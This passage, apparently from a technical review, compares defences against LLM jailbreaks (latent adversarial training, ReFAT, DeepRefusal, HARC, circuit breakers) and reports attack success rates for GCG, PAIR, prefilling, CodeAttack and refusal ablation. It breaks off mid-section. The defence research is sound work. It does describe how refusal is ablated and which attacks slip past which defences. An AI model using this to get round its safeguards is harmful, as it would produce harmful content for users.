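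The limit ε is hard to choose. In the two-number example from the earlier sections, an attack moved a prompt from (4, 3) to (1, 4), a distance of about 3.2. Training with ε = 3.5 would cover that point, but ε = 3 would not. The average harmless prompt, at (1, 2), was also about 3.2 away from (4, 3), so a model that learned to refuse everywhere within 3.5 units of (4, 3) would also refuse ordinary requests unless the utility loss prevented this. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room to separate attacks from harmless prompts, but the same conflict exists.

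### The methods side by side

In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared R2D2, CAT and LAT under the same attack, and tested their own version of LAT, which needs less computation. They used classifiers instead of chatbots. In the main test, three models labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and GCG succeeded if its suffix made the model give the wrong label. The table gives GCG's success rate on each model and the computation per training step on Llama 3.1 8B, as a multiple of LAT's.

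| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Pythia 1.4B | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99% | 97% | – |
| R2D2 | 58% | 35% | 19% | 22.5 |
| CAT | 8% | 35% | 19% | 1.1 |
| LAT | 2% | 10% | 14% | 1.0 |
| Low-rank LAT | 15% | 26% | 33% | 0.8 |

LAT did best on all three models and needed far less compute than R2D2, although He and colleagues note that R2D2 might improve with more rounds of training. Accuracy on unattacked reviews stayed at 94% or higher throughout. The ranking may not hold for jailbreaks, because these classifiers have two possible answers and a known correct one, whereas a chatbot can comply with a harmful request in many ways. He and colleagues leave open-ended text generation to future work.

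### Defending more than the last token

Even LAT has to run the model many times for each update. With eight steps of PGD, by He and colleagues' estimate, the inner attack uses about two thirds of the computation. Their version freezes the model and trains only a small correction, which it applies to the activation h at one layer:

Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R are a few perpendicular directions, and Rh gives the activation's components along them. The formula replaces those components with learned values, Wh + b, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. This extends the idea of the restoration experiment by Yu and colleagues, since training chooses both the directions and the values. The correction has at most about 0.02% as many trainable parameters as the full model.

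For defences based on directions, the most useful finding is that correcting the last 20 tokens of the suffix works better than correcting only the last one. On Pythia 1.4B, GCG succeeded 26% of the time against the wider correction and 61% against the narrower one. The difference comes from attention. Even if the correction perfectly restores the last token at layer 12, that token takes in some of the attack's changes from earlier tokens at layer 13. He et al. proved a lower bound on this leakage. They also proved that correcting a whole window of tokens limits it, assuming that the attack stays inside the window and that the correction brings every token there close to its unattacked state. Whether training achieves that closeness has to be tested empirically.

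The 61% figure suggests that a defence acting only at the end of the prompt, where researchers usually measure the refusal direction, may come too late. Corrections in late layers also did much worse than those in early or middle layers, probably because the attack had already affected too much of the computation.

To save more computation, He and colleagues searched for the shifts on a pruned copy of the model, then used them to train the full model. Removing a quarter of the neurons in the copy's feed-forward blocks cut computation by about a fifth but raised GCG's success rate on Pythia from 26% to 33%, the figure in the table. Removing half raised it to 89%, close to the 97% for an undefended model, because the shifts found on that copy had little effect on the full model and training against them gave little protection.

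The choice of neurons mattered just as much. When He and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highest on a combination of activation and gradient, GCG succeeded 33% of the time. When they chose neurons by differences in activation, an approach similar to the difference in means, it succeeded 97% of the time, slightly more than with a random choice. Attacks evidently do not always depend on the parts of a network where activations differ most.

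### Whether refusal becomes harder to ablate

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, tested whether training on perturbed activations spreads refusal over many directions, so that removing one no longer switches it off. They compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the standard chat model, one with further training on shifted embeddings, and one with latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbed activations at the fourth layer. For each version, they computed the refusal direction at layer 14 from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, ablated it at every layer and token, and made 520 harmful requests.

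They also took the difference in activations between the two prompts in each pair and applied singular value decomposition to these differences, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. The last two columns of the table give the shares for the top two directions.

| Version | Still refused after ablation | 95% interval | First component | Second component |
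|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.4% | 16.9–23.9% | 49% | 5% |
| Shifted embeddings | 38.1% | 33.9–42.3% | 44% | 5% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 13.7–20.1% | 54% | 20% |

Training on shifted embeddings made refusal harder to ablate, although ablation still stopped the model from refusing most requests. LAT probably left refusal about as easy to remove as before. Abbas and colleagues describe the LAT model as notably worse than the standard one, but the gap is only 18 of 520 requests and could easily be chance.

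They suggest that LAT concentrates refusal, so a single vector captures it better. The decomposition supports this only in part. The first component grew slightly, but the second grew from 5% to 20%, and a signal with two strong components should if anything be harder to remove with one vector. The claim that LAT produces an unusually effective direction has better support, since the direction from the LAT model removed more refusals than the others did in all three versions. The LAT model was slightly more robust to directions computed on the other versions, but this does little to protect an open-weight model because an attacker can always compute the model's own direction.

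These results concern abliteration, a harsher test than any prompt. LAT trains against shifts of limited size at one layer, whereas abliteration removes the whole component at every layer. A model could fail this test and still resist text attacks well. The study also covers only one model, from 2023.

### Training against an attacker that learns

All the methods so far fix the form of the attack in advance, as a suffix or a bounded shift. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, used a second language model as the attacker and trained it in turn with the defender. They began with a defender that already had circuit breakers, a defence that acts on the model's internal representations. To prepare the attacker, they had GPT-4o extract strategies from ten papers on jailbreaks. Each round then went as follows:

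1. The attacker, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, writes prompts for a large set of harmful goals, studies its failures and tries again. Wang and colleagues fine-tune it on the prompts that worked.
2. They then freeze the attacker and train the defender to refuse the successful prompts, mixing in ordinary conversations to keep it helpful. They restart from the original defender each time, so that it does not forget earlier lessons.

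They ran two rounds. To measure progress, they gave the attacker eight prompts for each of 100 new goals and counted a goal as a success if any of the eight worked. The last column of the table shows results for a separate model that was trained with LAT and that the attacker never trained against.

| Attacker | Original defender | Defender after round 1 | Defender after round 2 | LAT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
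| Before training | 55% | – | – | 39% |
| After round 1 | 73% | 4% | – | 57% |
| After round 2 | – | 9% | 7% | 60% |

Wang and colleagues summarise this as a fall from 73% to 7%. The 7% comes from an attacker that had trained against the previous defender and had not adapted to the final one. After round 1, letting the attacker adapt raised the ASR from 4% to 9%, a small increase that is uncertain with only 100 goals. The defence therefore seems to have blocked most of the attacks that this attacker could find.

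Another attacker might find more jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues first used an ordinary chat model with 7 billion parameters as the attacker, and its attack success rate against the original defender was only 8%, compared with 73% for the reasoning model.

The types of prompt that succeeded also changed. Role-play and fictional scenarios made up about a quarter of the attacker's successes against the original defender but less than 5% against the next one, where abstract technical language and indirect questions became the most common. This is what one would expect if training blocks one kind of attack and the attacker moves to another. But the categories describe the wording of prompts, and Wang and colleagues did not check whether the new prompts shifted activations in a new direction.

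The results for the LAT model are among the clearest evidence of what LAT misses. Two attacks that optimise strings of tokens never succeeded against it, and neither did AutoDAN or a random-search attack called Simple Adaptive Attack. But an attacker that rewrote requests in plain language succeeded on 39% of goals before it had any training, and on 60% after training against a different model. It would probably do better still if it trained against the LAT model itself.

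Some of those successes may be mild. One printed example splits a request into four questions about the physical properties of ordinary liquids, and direct answers would hardly help with the original goal. Teaching a model to refuse such questions risks over-refusal. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by also training on XSTest, a standard set of harmless prompts that sound alarming. However, their helpfulness tests cover skills such as coding and arithmetic and do not measure over-refusal.

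On those skills, the final defender averaged 56.3%, almost the same as the original's 56.2%, though its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 75.4% to 68.5%. The LAT model averaged 47.2%. Much of that gap comes from one coding test, MBPP, where the LAT model scored 3.8% and the original defender 57.2%. The two tied on another coding test, HumanEval, so the LAT model may have had trouble with MBPP's format rather than with programming in general.

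Training in turns also helped against attacks not used in training, but less reliably. The ASR of Simple Adaptive Attack fell from 100% on the original defender to 96% after one round and 38% after two. These figures come from a rule-based judge. A language-model judge found that the original defender already resisted most of these attacks, so the initial 100% probably overstates how often they elicited harmful responses.

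### Attacks that the training left out

A defence can also do very well against an adaptive attack if it was trained on that attack. *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* (Xing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Its attack, which requires control of the model while it runs, blends the activations of a harmful request with those of a similarly worded harmless request. The attack's ASR averaged 94.13% over five open models and four sets of requests.

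They then trained each model to refuse despite such blends, recomputing them from the current weights during training. They picked the proportions of each blend at random instead of searching for the most damaging ones, so they do not claim a true min-max defence. When they optimised the attack again on the defended models, the average ASR was 12.37%. It was 85.62% after training on harmless data alone, so nearly all the benefit came from the blends and the refusals paired with them. The judge counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained usable harmful content, and it agreed with human labels on 96 of 100 responses.

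The attacker could adapt only within the attack's own design, choosing new layers, tokens and proportions but still blending each request with the same harmless partner. The attack was also designed to suppress the same list of refusal phrases that the training reinforced. When Xing and colleagues left out the part of the loss that rewards those phrases, the ASR rose to 28.70%, so much of the protection depends on the model using stock refusals. An attacker with a different objective might get around this protection.

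Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the defended models on GCG, refusal ablation or any other attack. They also did not measure how the models handled harmless requests. This matters because some of the training blends were up to four-fifths harmless, and a model that learns to refuse those blends may also refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

The low-rank defence shows how training against one kind of change can leave a model vulnerable to another. On Qwen 2.5 3B, GCG fooled the defended classifier 26% of the time, while suffixes made of random tokens, normally the weaker attack, fooled it 38% of the time. He et al. suggest that the random suffixes exploited a bias towards positive labels that GCG had not fully exposed.

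LeVi and colleagues warn of a similar effect from their own method. A developer could use recycled suffixes to make the inner search much faster, but attacks that start so close to success may all follow one narrow path, and a model trained on them could become less robust to the variety of real jailbreaks. They did not test this. If they are right, R2D2 may have the same problem, because its pool carries suffixes forward from one stage of training to the next. Starting some searches from scratch would add variety but lose some of the time that recycling saves.

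## Training that changes how refusal is represented: ReFAT and HARC

Latent adversarial training uses most of its computation to search for the shift in activations that makes the model fail. If attacks all lower the same refusal component, a developer could remove that component instead of searching. Yu and colleagues did this in ReFAT (Refusal Feature Adversarial Training), which ablates the refusal direction while the model is learning to refuse. The model then has to recognise harmful requests by other means, so an attacker who suppresses the refusal direction should gain less.

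### How ReFAT works

The training data pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. Training repeats three steps:

1. Every four updates, take 32 harmful and 32 harmless training requests and recompute the refusal direction at every layer. The weights have changed in the meantime, so the old direction may no longer fit.
2. With probability p, ablate that direction from the activations of the harmful requests, in roughly the last three quarters of the layers. Leave the harmless requests alone.
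3. Adjust the weights to make the refusals and the helpful answers more likely.

Write x for a harmful request and y for its refusal, and z for a harmless request and u for its answer. The loss, averaged over the training examples, is

L = −p log P(y | x, direction ablated) − (1 − p) log P(y | x) − log P(u | z)

Yu and colleagues tried four values of p and chose 0.5. At that value, if a model gives the refusal with probability 0.9 normally but only 0.1 after ablation, the first term is about 1.15 and the second about 0.05, so nearly all of the loss comes from failing to refuse without the usual signal. After training, the model runs without ablation.

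Their usual version of ablation adds back the average refusal component of harmless prompts. They left this step out during training because it slowed the process and made little difference. The printed formula subtracts the whole refusal vector, but their text describes removing only the part of the activation that lies along it. In the two-number example, subtraction moves the average harmful prompt from (5, 2) to (1, 2), matching the average harmless prompt, while ablation moves it to (0, 2).

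To justify replacing the search with ablation, Yu and colleagues compared the refusal direction with 99 random vectors of the same length. They added each vector to the activations and measured how far it moved the model from refusal towards compliance. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked close to the most damaging, and they concluded that ablation approximates the worst possible shift. But 99 random vectors are a poor substitute for a gradient search, because a random vector in thousands of dimensions has almost no component along any direction that affects refusal.

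### Comparison with other adversarial training

Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests, plus 150 harmless prompts from XSTest. They then attacked the models with 400 other harmful requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench, and averaged the verdicts of three automated judges. The table gives the ASR of GCG and of refusal ablation. "Refusal training" uses the same data as ReFAT, but without ablation during training.

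| Training | GCG, Llama | GCG, Mistral | GCG, Gemma | Ablation, Llama | Ablation, Mistral | Ablation, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 63.5% | 61.4% | 53.3% | 85.6% | 92.8% |
| Refusal training | 28.3% | 57.5% | 54.7% | 50.8% | 70.0% | 44.2% |
| R2D2 | 22.5% | 22.7% | – | 43.9% | 44.6% | – |
| CAT | 11.8% | 19.9% | 14.9% | 36.5% | 67.2% | 64.4% |
| LAT | 9.06% | – | – | 45.0% | – | – |
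| ReFAT | 13.3% | 16.6% | 11.6% | 10.4% | 21.1% | 18.8% |

ReFAT roughly halved GCG's success rate on Llama. LAT and CAT did slightly better there, though CAT beat ReFAT by only about six requests in 400. On Mistral and Gemma, ReFAT had the lowest attack success rates. Refusal training barely helped against GCG, so ReFAT's benefit comes from the ablation rather than the extra refusal examples.

The results for PAIR, which rewrites requests in ordinary language, are more impressive because nothing in the training resembles it. PAIR succeeded on 11.5% of requests to the ReFAT version of Llama, compared with 16.1% for CAT and 20.7% for LAT. ReFAT also did best against PAIR on Mistral (21.8%) and Gemma (8.75%). The other two attacks, AutoDAN and a set of handwritten jailbreaks, are weak tests of the defences on Llama because they succeeded less often on the undefended model (2.07% and 7.13%)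 than plain requests did (10.4%).

ReFAT also takes less compute than R2D2, CAT and LAT. An ordinary training step takes one forward pass, which runs the model on an input, and one backward pass, which computes gradients. The equivalent step takes 2,566 forward and 6 backward passes in R2D2, 11 of each in CAT and LAT, and 1.5 forward passes and 1 backward pass in ReFAT. Yu and colleagues report that ReFAT reduces compute 1,700 times relative to R2D2 and 10 times relative to CAT and LAT. The first figure seems to count only forward passes. Counting both kinds gives reductions of about 1,000 times and 9 times.

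ReFAT reduced usefulness only slightly. On 100 held-out XSTest prompts, compliance stayed near 97% on Llama and 89% on Gemma. On Mistral it fell from 92.4% to 88.4%, compared with 80.0% under R2D2. These prompts come from the same collection as some of the training data, which probably inflates the scores of every method trained on that collection. Yu and colleagues also counted refusals on 5,700 exam questions, and no ReFAT model refused more than six.

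### How hard the tests were

On Llama, ReFAT made its largest gain against refusal ablation, cutting the attack's success rate from 53.3% to 10.4%, but it had trained against almost the same operation. The result shows that refusal depends less on one computed direction, but is weak evidence about an attacker who looks for a different direction. Ablation still raised the success rate of plain requests to the ReFAT versions of Mistral and Gemma from 5 to 6% to about 20%.

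The text attacks ran at their default settings, so GCG searched for suffixes that make the model open its reply compliantly. This may be a poor test of ReFAT. In Yu and colleagues' examples, refusal ablation makes the trained model open with a friendly or playful phrase, but then it refuses or explains why the request is harmful. If GCG's suffixes have a similar effect, the search could reach a low loss without obtaining a harmful answer. Yu and colleagues did not try adaptive attacks that target text further into the reply or search directly for prompts that suppress whatever signal ReFAT leaves in place.

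The comparison also favoured ReFAT a little. The researchers chose its settings by comparing variants on 40 AdvBench requests, but kept the published settings for CAT and R2D2 after finding that small changes often made those methods much worse. They acknowledge that a more careful search might improve those methods' results. For LAT, they used a model released by its developers, which had been trained on different data.

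Some GCG prompts that still worked on the defended Llama made it respond in unusual language. In one printed case the model apologises in Italian and then complies, and in another it answers in slangy English. Yu and colleagues point out that the harmless instructions used to compute their refusal direction look nothing like this. A direction computed from standard English may be a poor match for the refusal signal in Italian, in which case ablating it during training would not teach the model to refuse without that signal. They recommend computing the direction from more varied instructions. They did not measure how often a change of language accounted for an attack's success, or test whether asking in another language would be enough without GCG.

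### DeepRefusal and a fixed direction

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, kept the idea of training under ablation but varied where it happens. Their method, DeepRefusal, computes one refusal direction before training and never updates it. For each training example it makes two random choices. A whole layer becomes eligible for ablation with probability p, and within an eligible layer each token loses its refusal component with probability p. For an activation h, the rule is

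h′ = h − Q M (r̂ · h) r̂

where Q is 1 for an eligible layer and M is 1 for a chosen token, and both are otherwise 0. With p = 0.5, ablation hits about a quarter of all combinations of layer and token, in a new pattern each time. These include tokens in the reply, so the model has to recover its refusal from many different partial failures.

DeepRefusal also targets prefilling, an attack in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Safety training mostly affects the opening of a reply, so a model that is already partway through a harmful answer tends to continue it. Xie and colleagues therefore train the model on examples that begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal.

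The table shows how much each part contributed on Llama 3 8B. In the ablation attack, the attacker computed a new direction from the defended model. The last column gives refusals of 200 harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts, where Xie and colleagues report them separately.

| Training | GCG | Prefilling | Ablation | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 86.8% | 92.5% | – |
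| Refusal training | 62.0% | 82.7% | 83.5% | 39.5% |
| Harmful openings only | 50.0% | 3.0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| Random ablation only | 50.0% | 83.7% | 0.0% | – |
| Both (DeepRefusal) | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 28.5% |

Each part of the training blocks the attack it imitates but has almost no effect on the other attack. Used alone, either part makes the model more vulnerable to GCG than it was before any extra training, but together they cut GCG's success rate to 2%. Xie and colleagues tested GCG on at most 100 requests, but the gap between 50% and 2% is far too large to be chance. They do not explain why the combination works so much better. A plausible reason is that GCG both weakens the refusal signal and forces a compliant opening, so a model has to withstand both.

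The protection also makes the model refuse more harmless prompts, and both effects depend on p. At p = 0.3, ablation succeeded 73.5% of the time. At p = 0.5, it succeeded 3.3% of the time (a second measurement of the setting listed as 0.2% above), and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 23.5% to 28.5%. At p = 1, the model refused 49.5% of harmless prompts. DeepRefusal also lowered Llama's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, from 6.89 to 5.94, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of minimal degradation.

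Results on other models were less consistent than the headline reduction of about 95% in ASR suggests. On Mistral 7B, CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task, still succeeded 73.5% of the time, against 86.5% with no defence. The Llama 2 7B results show most clearly how the training changes refusal. Ablating the original model's refusal direction never jailbroke the defended version, but ablating a direction recomputed from the defended version succeeded 36.9% of the time. Training had evidently moved part of the refusal signal, and anyone with the weights could find it again by the same method. Xie and colleagues call attacks on hidden activations unrealistically strong, which is reasonable for a hosted chatbot, but people who download open models routinely use abliteration.

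### Conflicting results on ReFAT

Yu and colleagues recompute the refusal direction because the model keeps changing. Xie and colleagues tried this in a variant of their own method, DeepRefusal, and found that the recomputed directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal. On Llama 3 8B, ablation attacks succeeded against that variant 75.8% of the time and prefilling attacks 76.2%. Yu and colleagues reported 10.4% for ablation on the same model after ReFAT. The two experiments used different training data, ablated different tokens and layers, and differed in the exact attack. Even against the undefended model, ablation succeeded on 53.3% of requests in one study and 92.5% in the other. The variant was also not ReFAT, so its results mainly show that recomputing the direction can fail badly.

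A direct re-test was much less favourable to ReFAT. For *INSEP*, a paper proposing a rival defence, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) retrained ReFAT at its published settings on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They tested it against prefilling and four attacks that edit the weights to remove refusal. The editing attacks worked from the defended model, and an automatic search chose the layer where each edit did most to remove refusal without damaging the model. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1.

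Averaged over all attacks and models, the score (lower is better) was 0.586 with ReFAT and 0.499 with no defence. ReFAT did worse than no defence against ordinary refusal ablation (0.643 vs 0.455) and prefilling (0.503 vs 0.339). It helped only against Heretic, a public tool that tunes its own edit, where it lowered the score from 0.820 to 0.704. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, ReFAT did better than no defence on three of the eight models, including a version of Mistral 7B.

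It is odd that training under ablation made ablation work better, and this may partly reflect how Brugere and colleagues rebuilt ReFAT. They were promoting a competing defence and did not tune ReFAT for each model. But they retrained it with three random seeds and tested every defence against the same attacks, so one bad run probably doesn't explain the result. Until someone independently reproduces the original result, ReFAT's resistance to attackers who have the model's weights is doubtful.

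Brugere and colleagues ran no attacks that search for prompts, so their re-test provides no evidence about GCG or PAIR. Its results are consistent with Xie and colleagues' account of prefilling, since adding harmful openings to ReFAT's training substantially reduced the damage from prefilling attacks on Qwen 2.5 7B. Brugere and colleagues list DeepRefusal among earlier defences but did not test it.

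### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

ReFAT and DeepRefusal both treat refusal as one signal that attacks suppress. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates it into a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, building on Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model can recognise harm without preparing to refuse. Each direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The harmfulness direction is measured at the last token of the request, and the refusal direction at the tokens that the chat format adds just before the reply. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions are most similar around layer 12 and diverge in later layers. In Qwen 2.5 7B, their cosine similarity is only 0.05 to 0.17 through most of the network.

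Chua and colleagues then computed two more directions from the first 32 tokens of the reply. The response harmfulness direction is the average for harmful answers minus the average for harmless ones. The response refusal direction is the average for refusals minus the average for harmful answers. The models would normally refuse to write harmful answers, so Chua and colleagues used refusal ablation to obtain them.

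They used these four directions to examine three kinds of successful jailbreak. DAN prompts the model to play a persona without rules, PAIR rewrites the request until it looks innocent, and CodeAttack hides the request in code. The table summarises their findings in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Attack | Harmfulness, end of prompt | Refusal, end of prompt | Both signals, during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
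| DAN | Active | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Below the level of harmless prompts | Active | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

Under DAN and PAIR attacks, the model's activations during its reply resemble those during any other harmful answer. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model detects that its reply is harmful, but too late to change it.

This qualifies the claim by Yu and colleagues that attacks share one universal mechanism, because on this evidence PAIR can succeed while the refusal direction is still active. The conflict may come partly from definitions. Yu and colleagues measured a single direction at the last token of the user's turn, which may mix harmfulness with refusal. Restoring a mixed component could stop DAN by bringing back the refusal signal and stop PAIR by bringing back the harmfulness signal. Their restoration result would then be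 correct even though the two attacks work differently.

The three patterns are less clear on Qwen, where DAN and PAIR prompts both kept moderate to high levels of both signals, so suppression can't fully explain why the model complied. The directions are not always distinct either, since Qwen's two response directions had a similarity of 0.69 at layer 27. Chua and colleagues observed these patterns but did not run the obvious test of their account, which is to restore one signal at a time and see which attacks stop. They left out GCG because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed it, so the comparison does not show which pattern gradient-based searches follow.

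### Coupling the two signals

HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) tries to make the two signals rise together, so that an attack that hides one will still set off the other. Let a be the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and b the similarity between the activation just before the reply and the refusal direction. For a harmful prompt, the loss is

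max(0, m − a) + max(0, m − b)

with m = 0.5, so it is zero once both similarities reach 0.5. A prompt with a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, roughly the pattern that DAN produces, has a loss of 0.4, all of it from the weak refusal signal. For a harmless prompt the loss is max(0, a) + max(0, b), which penalises any activation of either signal. The same two formulas apply to the response directions, using the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply.

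Training also includes ordinary examples of refusing harmful requests and a heavily weighted penalty for changing the model's behaviour on harmless ones. It acts on two layers at first and four later, selecting layers where the harmfulness and refusal directions are most distinct but each still matches its counterpart in the reply. Every 200 steps it recomputes the directions and blends 30% of each new one with 70% of the old, which may avoid some of the instability that Xie and colleagues encountered.

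"Coupling" is too strong a name for this loss. It adds two terms that don't depend on each other, so nothing in the formula forces refusal to rise when harmfulness does. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling is indirect. Coupling did appear in practice, since the harmfulness and refusal directions became much more similar in the trained layers. DAN and PAIR prompts also moved to where plain harmful requests lie.

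CodeAttack prompts stayed near the harmless ones. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which they say has almost no gradient when an activation is at right angles to both directions. But cosine similarity changes fastest at a right angle, which suggests the opposite. A simpler explanation is that the training data contained plain harmful requests and no code-disguised ones, so the loss was never applied to such prompts. If so, adding them might help, but the defence would then depend on developers anticipating each new disguise.

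### HARC's results and the attacks it faced

Chua and colleagues tested HARC on 100 harmful behaviours with PAIR, CodeAttack, PAP (which uses persuasive arguments) and DeepInception (which nests the request inside stories). Their "attack success rate" is the mean of GPT-4o's grades for the answers, rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1. A model that met every request with a warning or general remarks could therefore score 0.25 without giving harmful help. The table gives the average score across the four attacks and the share of safe XSTest prompts that each model refused.

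| Training | Harm score, Llama 3.1 8B | Safe prompts refused | Harm score, Qwen 2.5 7B | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.632 | 9.1% |
| Refusal training | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.257 | 33.9% |
| Preference training | 0.067 | 48.8% | 0.324 | 16.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.509 | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 0.019 | 100% |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.133 | 2.6% |

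HARC was the only method that gave both models a low harm score and fewer refusals of safe prompts than their original versions, though its harm score was not always the lowest. General ability hardly changed. Three training runs with different random seeds gave similar results.

Some of the rival defences look badly trained. Chua and colleagues had to rebuild RepBend, another defence that reshapes activations, from its published description. Their version refused every safe prompt on Qwen and scored 0.100 on a conversation test where the original model scored 0.824, which suggests that the training run failed. They also report trouble getting circuit breakers to work well on Qwen.

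The more reliable comparison is between versions of HARC. On Llama, refusal training with the penalty for changing harmless behaviour gave a harm score of 0.233 over three of the attacks. Adding the loss on the prompt directions cut this to 0.120, adding the loss on the response directions instead cut it to 0.113, and adding both gave 0.120. On Qwen, the prompt loss alone did better than both together (0.147 against 0.173). The directions are therefore useful, but the signal during the reply, the paper's main discovery, adds no robustness once training covers the prompt. The full version did refuse fewer safe prompts, by about eight in 250 on Qwen and one in 250 on Llama.

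HARC remained weak against CodeAttack, whose score fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 on Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 on Qwen. It did better on Llama 3.1 70B, where CodeAttack fell from 0.688 to 0.242 and the other three attacks fell to below 0.01. However, over-refusal increased more on the larger models. On CoCoNot, a second test of unnecessary refusals, the rate rose from 2.0% to 7.4% on Llama 70B and from 2.7% to 14.8% on Qwen 72B.

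All four attacks use only text, and all were static, since the prompts came from sets that the attacks' developers had already released. Chua and colleagues say that they did not test an attacker who knows about the coupling, and that such tests are necessary before anyone makes strong claims about deployment. The most direct test would search for prompts that keep all four signals low. CodeAttack already partly does this without any search.

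Chua and colleagues tested an attacker who can retrain the model. Retraining on about 160 harmful examples returned Llama to its original behaviour, roughly as quickly as it undid plain refusal training. They suggest that HARC does little damage and is easy to reverse because it changes only a small part of the model's activations. They did not try refusal ablation on the HARC-trained model. Making the two directions more alike could help an attacker who uses ablation, since removing one would then remove much of the other.

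## Circuit breakers and the attacks that re-tested them

ReFAT, DeepRefusal and HARC all try to keep a model's refusal signal working under attack. If an attack gets past the refusal, the model can still write the harmful answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues, some of whom had developed GCG, tried to stop the model from completing that answer. They trained models so that their activations break down once they start to represent harmful content.

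### How representation rerouting works

Zou and colleagues' method, representation rerouting, uses two sets of text. One contains harmful answers written by an uncensored model. The other shows what the model should keep doing, and contains ordinary conversations, harmless XSTest prompts and, for Llama 3, refusals. They keep a frozen copy of the original model for comparison and train a small set of added weights.

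Write h for the original model's activation at a given token and layer, and h′ for the new model's activation at the same place. The two losses are

harmful text: max(0, cos(h, h′))

harmless text: ‖h − h′‖

The first loss is the cosine similarity between the old and new activations, and it reaches zero once they are at right angles. If the original activation on a harmful answer is (4, 3), the loss is 1 if the model leaves it unchanged and 0 if the model moves it to (−3, 4). The second loss is the distance an activation moves on harmless text, so a shift from (1, 2) to (1, 3) gives a loss of 1. At the start of training all the weight is on the first loss, and by the end the two count equally. The whole process takes about 20 minutes on one data-centre graphics processor.

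The first loss only rules out certain directions for harmful activations, so the new activations can point almost anywhere else. In practice, the model often starts a harmful answer and then stops or produces nonsense.

Zou and colleagues call the method "attack-agnostic" because, they argue, the representation behind a harmful answer does not depend on the attack that elicited it. Rerouting does not stop an attack from moving the model from refusal to compliance, but it changes what the model then writes, so it should not matter whether attacks converge on one compliance direction or use several. Strengthening refusal, by contrast, mostly protects the first words of a reply.

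The argument holds only if the harmful training text covers every kind of harm that matters. Zou and colleagues tested this by training on one category at a time. When they trained a model only on cybercrime, attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time on cybercrime but 80.1% of the time on misinformation. Developers therefore have to anticipate each type of harm, though not each attack. The argument also depends on the model representing a harmful answer in much the same way however the conversation reached it, and later work on longer conversations cast doubt on this.

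### The original tests

Zou and colleagues tested the method on *HarmBench* requests. The table gives the ASR before and after training. In the embedding attack, the attacker optimises vectors that replace a suffix's tokens. In the activation attack, the attacker computes a direction from pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and adds it to the activations while the model runs.

| Attack | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral 7B, rerouted | Llama 3 8B, original | Llama 3 8B, rerouted |
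|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Activation | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The activation attack gives the most direct evidence about shared directions. Pushing the original Llama 3's activations along a direction closely related to refusal produced harmful answers to nearly every request, but the same kind of push rarely did after rerouting. The prefilling results also fit the theory, since a forced compliant opening no longer led to a harmful answer. R2D2, which is trained on GCG attacks, let through fewer of them (7.8%) than the rerouted Mistral model did, but it let through 46.9% of prefilling attacks.

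The models lost almost none of their general ability. Llama 3's MT-Bench score fell from 8.05 to 8.00 out of ten. But it refused 6.2% of ordinary requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, up from 2.2%.

Some of the benefit may come from the training data rather than from rerouting. Zou and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the same text to read the model's activations during the reply and stop the model when it detected harm. Over five tests on Llama 3, in which the attackers didn't know about the classifier, the average attack success rate was 32.6% for the original model, 6.8% with the classifier and 3.1% with rerouting.

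The attacks on the rerouted models were also only weakly adaptive. GCG and the embedding attack were optimised against the defended weights, but their target was still the usual compliant opening, and nobody adjusted them after seeing how the defence made them fail.

### The embedding attack, repeated

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, re-ran the embedding attack on the released models. They suspected a problem because an attacker who can choose any input embeddings should nearly always succeed, so a low attack success rate with such an attack usually means the search was poor.

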